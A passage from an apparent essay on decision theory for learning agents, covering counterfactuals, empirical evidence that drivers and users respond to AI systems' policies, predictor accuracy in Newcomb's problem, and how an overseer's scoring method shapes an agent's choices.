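Critics worry that such an imagined world could differ from the real one in irrelevant ways. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left pays 10 and going right pays 5. A program that still goes right after this might be likely only in very unusual worlds, including some where going right pays 100. The agent might then go right in the real world because of a reward that exists only in the imagined one. Taylor replies that it is even stranger to imagine a program that maximizes its reward and still chooses the worse option, but acknowledges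 that the theory is not yet well worked out.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that agents may invent counterfactuals, but reply that this doesn't explain how intelligent agents make good decisions. An agent that takes a five-dollar bill instead of a ten still ends up with less money, whether or not it invented its counterfactuals.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) proposes a measure that makes this kind of comparison precise. It scores a decision theory d by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made a whole population follow d. The score is still counterfactual, but it concerns which kind of agent to create, and a designer can sometimes find the answer by building each kind and comparing the results. The designer's question can therefore have an answer even if nonrealism about an agent's own alternatives is correct.

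### Do drivers exploit cautious cars?

How much this matters in practice depends on how often real environments respond to an agent's policy. The usual example is human drivers taking advantage of cautious self-driving cars. This counts as a response to the policy only if the drivers act on how they expect the car to drive, not just on what it is doing at the time.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, measured how much space drivers left when they changed lanes in front of another vehicle. Their 25,906 short recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars contained 706 lane changes in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven vehicles. At similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

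The two groups overlap a lot. A randomly chosen gap in front of the Waymo car would be shorter than one from the other group only about 57% of the time. But gaps under five metres were rarer in front of the Waymo car, at 9.1% compared with 14.4%.

The difference is real, but its cause is uncertain. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the Waymo car leaves more space ahead of it, which may make short gaps possible. A driver who sees a space and moves into it is responding to the car's action, and would do the same if a cautious person were driving. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars add a buffer of at least two metres, but if the extra space attracts more drivers, the buffer could change the behaviour it was based on.

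Other studies give some evidence that expectations matter. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites an earlier field experiment in which people drove differently behind a self-driving car only when they could recognize it as one. It also cites a test with 18 participants, who accepted smaller gaps around self-driving cars but did not follow them differently.

But drivers may be responding to their general trust in self-driving technology rather than to the policy of the particular car. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports a dispute over whether drivers act on this trust or exploit how self-driving cars behave. If trust is the explanation, reprogramming one car would make little difference until people changed their minds about such cars in general.

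A better test is to vary the car's behaviour, as *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) did in a driving simulator. People responded differently to cars that yielded, cars that did not, and cars that adapted to them. But the researchers modelled each driver's acceleration as a reaction to the current state of both vehicles, so their results may reflect what the car was doing at the time.

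The closest evidence that people respond to an agent's policy comes from an online experiment in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). When a simulated self-driving car followed a policy of punishing people who took its right of way, they did so again significantly less often. The scenario was highly simplified, so the experiment shows that such a response can occur but not how large it is on real roads.

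Other evidence is anecdotal. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* describes one driver who admits to the practice. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo has made its cars "confidently assertive". A Waymo manager told Bindley that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. This explains why the company changed its policy, but it doesn't show that drivers exploited the cars, since passive cars could disrupt traffic even if nobody did.

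### Users who adapt to an algorithm

The evidence for recommender systems is clearer, because researchers have separated what a system does from what people believe about it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized experiment with 750 people and a music player they built. They gave participants different descriptions of how the algorithm learned their tastes, while controlling which songs it played.

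Participants who heard that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes clicked the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it mainly used listening time. Behaviour also differed between participants who expected personal recommendations at the end and those who did not. The researchers argue that participants' wish to please them cannot explain these results.

In a survey after the experiment, nearly half the participants said they adapted their behaviour to real recommender systems. Some ignored songs or videos they liked to avoid too many similar recommendations. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. These are self-reports, whereas the experiment measured the difference in clicks.

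A recommender that learns from clicks therefore collects data that depend partly on how users think it uses their clicks. If it switched to listening time and users found out, its old records would no longer show how they behave. But Cen and colleagues told participants how the algorithm worked. On a real platform, users have to guess, and a change that nobody notices might not affect their behavior.

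Several recent studies measure how people adapt to other AI systems. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a game in groups of three. Each player chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average won. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 when they knew their opponents were ChatGPT and Claude. Those who chose zero against ChatGPT and Claude said they expected the models to reason well or to cooperate.

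Both models actually chose 50. The students had adapted to a mistaken forecast, but this did them little harm because any number below 50 wins against two opponents who both choose 50. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in April 2024, so it is weak evidence of how people would play against current models.

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that people present themselves as more analytical when they think an AI is assessing them, because they believe AI values analytical traits. An employer that trained a selection system on applications written for human readers could therefore receive different applications once candidates knew about the system.

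*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. A value that an agent learns in one country might therefore be wrong in the other, even if the agent follows the same policy.

These experiments show that people respond to their beliefs about AI systems, but they don't show how much reward a system would gain or lose by changing its policy. A designer would need to know this to judge whether ordinary action values are good enough.

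### How accurate does a predictor have to be?

In Newcomb's problem, an open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability R, agents who take only the closed box get an average of $1,000,000R, while agents who take both get $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − R). Neal notes that one-boxers do better whenever R is above 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss for the usual disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers to arise.

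Neal argues that a predictor could reach moderate accuracy by sorting people into groups. In one invented example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each group, it is right more often about two-boxers than about one-boxers. If it randomizes some of its forecasts, it can predict both types with 77% accuracy. Two other examples give accuracies of 71% and 94%.

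There is a little real evidence about how well people's choices can be predicted. In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. No such program existed, but the researchers later found a simple rule that would have been right about 70% of the time. Neal warns that this figure is probably too high, because they chose the rule using data from the same 40 people.

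The predictor's accuracy alone does not determine which policy earns more. In Neal's example, someone in the first group could become a one-boxer without changing the forecast, because it depends only on the group. Sjölander therefore looks at how much the agent's decision theory affects the prediction. Let Δ be the amount by which changing the agent from a one-boxer to a two-boxer raises the probability that the predictor expects two boxes. The change gains $1,000 from the open box and loses an average of $1,000,000 × Δ from the closed one, so being a two-boxer is better only if Δ is below 0.001.

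Δ is 0 for a predictor that uses only fixed groups, even if the predictor is right 94% of the time. In the partly Newcomblike example above, Δ is w, and the threshold is 5/10. So evidence that people can predict an AI system's behaviour doesn't by itself show that the system's environment is Newcomblike in the relevant sense. Their forecasts would also have to change when the system's policy changed.

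Software can face much more responsive predictors than people can, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that successful software normally exists in many copies, and expects those copies to make more autonomous decisions in the future.

### When the reward comes from an overseer

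Oesterheld mainly asks which decision theory an agent follows if it tries to maximize a score from an overseer. The overseer wants good outcomes and scores the agent on an estimate of how good the outcome is. Both the agent and the overseer may have to reason about a predictor, and they may do it differently.

Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional expectation, E[U | a], where U is the utility and a the action. Causal decision theory uses E[U | do(a)], which treats the action as an outside intervention that cannot affect an earlier forecast. Suppose a predictor is right 90% of the time, and the overseer sees the agent's choice but never sees the money. If a causal overseer thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty, the scores are:

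| Overseer's method | Score for one box | Score for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| Causal | 500,000 | 501,000 |

An agent that wants the highest score takes one box under the evidential overseer and both boxes under the causal overseer. The agent's own decision theory makes no difference, because the score depends only on its action and the overseer's beliefs.

If the overseer counts the money before giving the score, both kinds of overseer give the same score for the same amount, so the agent has to predict the amount. An evidential agent expects more money from taking one box, and a causal agent expects $1,000 more from taking both, so the agent's decision theory determines its choice.

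Oesterheld proves in general that the agent's decision theory determines its choices when the reward depends on the state of the world, and that the overseer's does when the reward depends only on the overseer's judgement of the action. Designers who want the overseer's decision theory to determine the choices should therefore have the overseer score actions before it sees their results. This makes the reward less accurate, which could slow down learning. If the overseer uses both the action and its results, the designers need to make the two decision theories agree.

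The proof covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and it leaves open which decision theory describes actual learning algorithms. But if the overseer gives each action a fixed score, a Q-learner faces an ordinary bandit problem and will learn to take the action with the higher score. It can do this without understanding the predictor, because the overseer already took the predictor into account when scoring the actions.

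This solution fails if the overseer scores each randomly drawn action using all the information the predictor had. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses only p, the agent's probability of taking one box. An overseer that also knows p learns nothing more about the prediction from the action. Even an evidential overseer would then score taking one box at 10p and taking both at 5 + 10p, so the learner would again move towards taking both. To avoid this, the overseer would have to score the policy rather than the individual action.

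### Trained without predictors, deployed among them

A system may also learn its values before any predictor is present, as in the trial of a self-driving car that Bell and colleagues imagine. The following invented rewards show what can happen once other drivers learn how the car drives:

| The car's style that day | Drivers don't know the style | Drivers expect a careful car | Drivers expect an assertive car |
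|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Assertive | 8 | 5 | 9 |

During the trial, the car learns the values in the first column, 10 and 8. Both are correct, and the random choice of style rules out hidden common causes. The developer therefore deploys a policy of always driving carefully. Once other drivers know this, the car earns 6 a day. If it had always driven assertively, it would have earned 9.

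If the developer stops training at deployment, the system keeps the values 10 and 8. They still describe how one day of careful or assertive driving would turn out among drivers with no particular expectations, but they no longer describe what either action earns on the road or what would happen if the developer changed the policy.

Continued learning would correct the car's values but not its choice. The value of careful driving would fall to 6. On the rare days when the car explored the assertive style, other drivers would still expect it to be careful, so the car would earn 5. Careful driving would remain the better action, and the policy would be ratifiable.

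The developer could at least notice that the car earns 6 a day although its values predict 10. But new roadworks or heavier traffic could cause the same shortfall, and the shortfall doesn't show that another policy would earn 9. To find that out, the developer would have to switch the car to assertive driving and keep it there until other drivers came to expect it.
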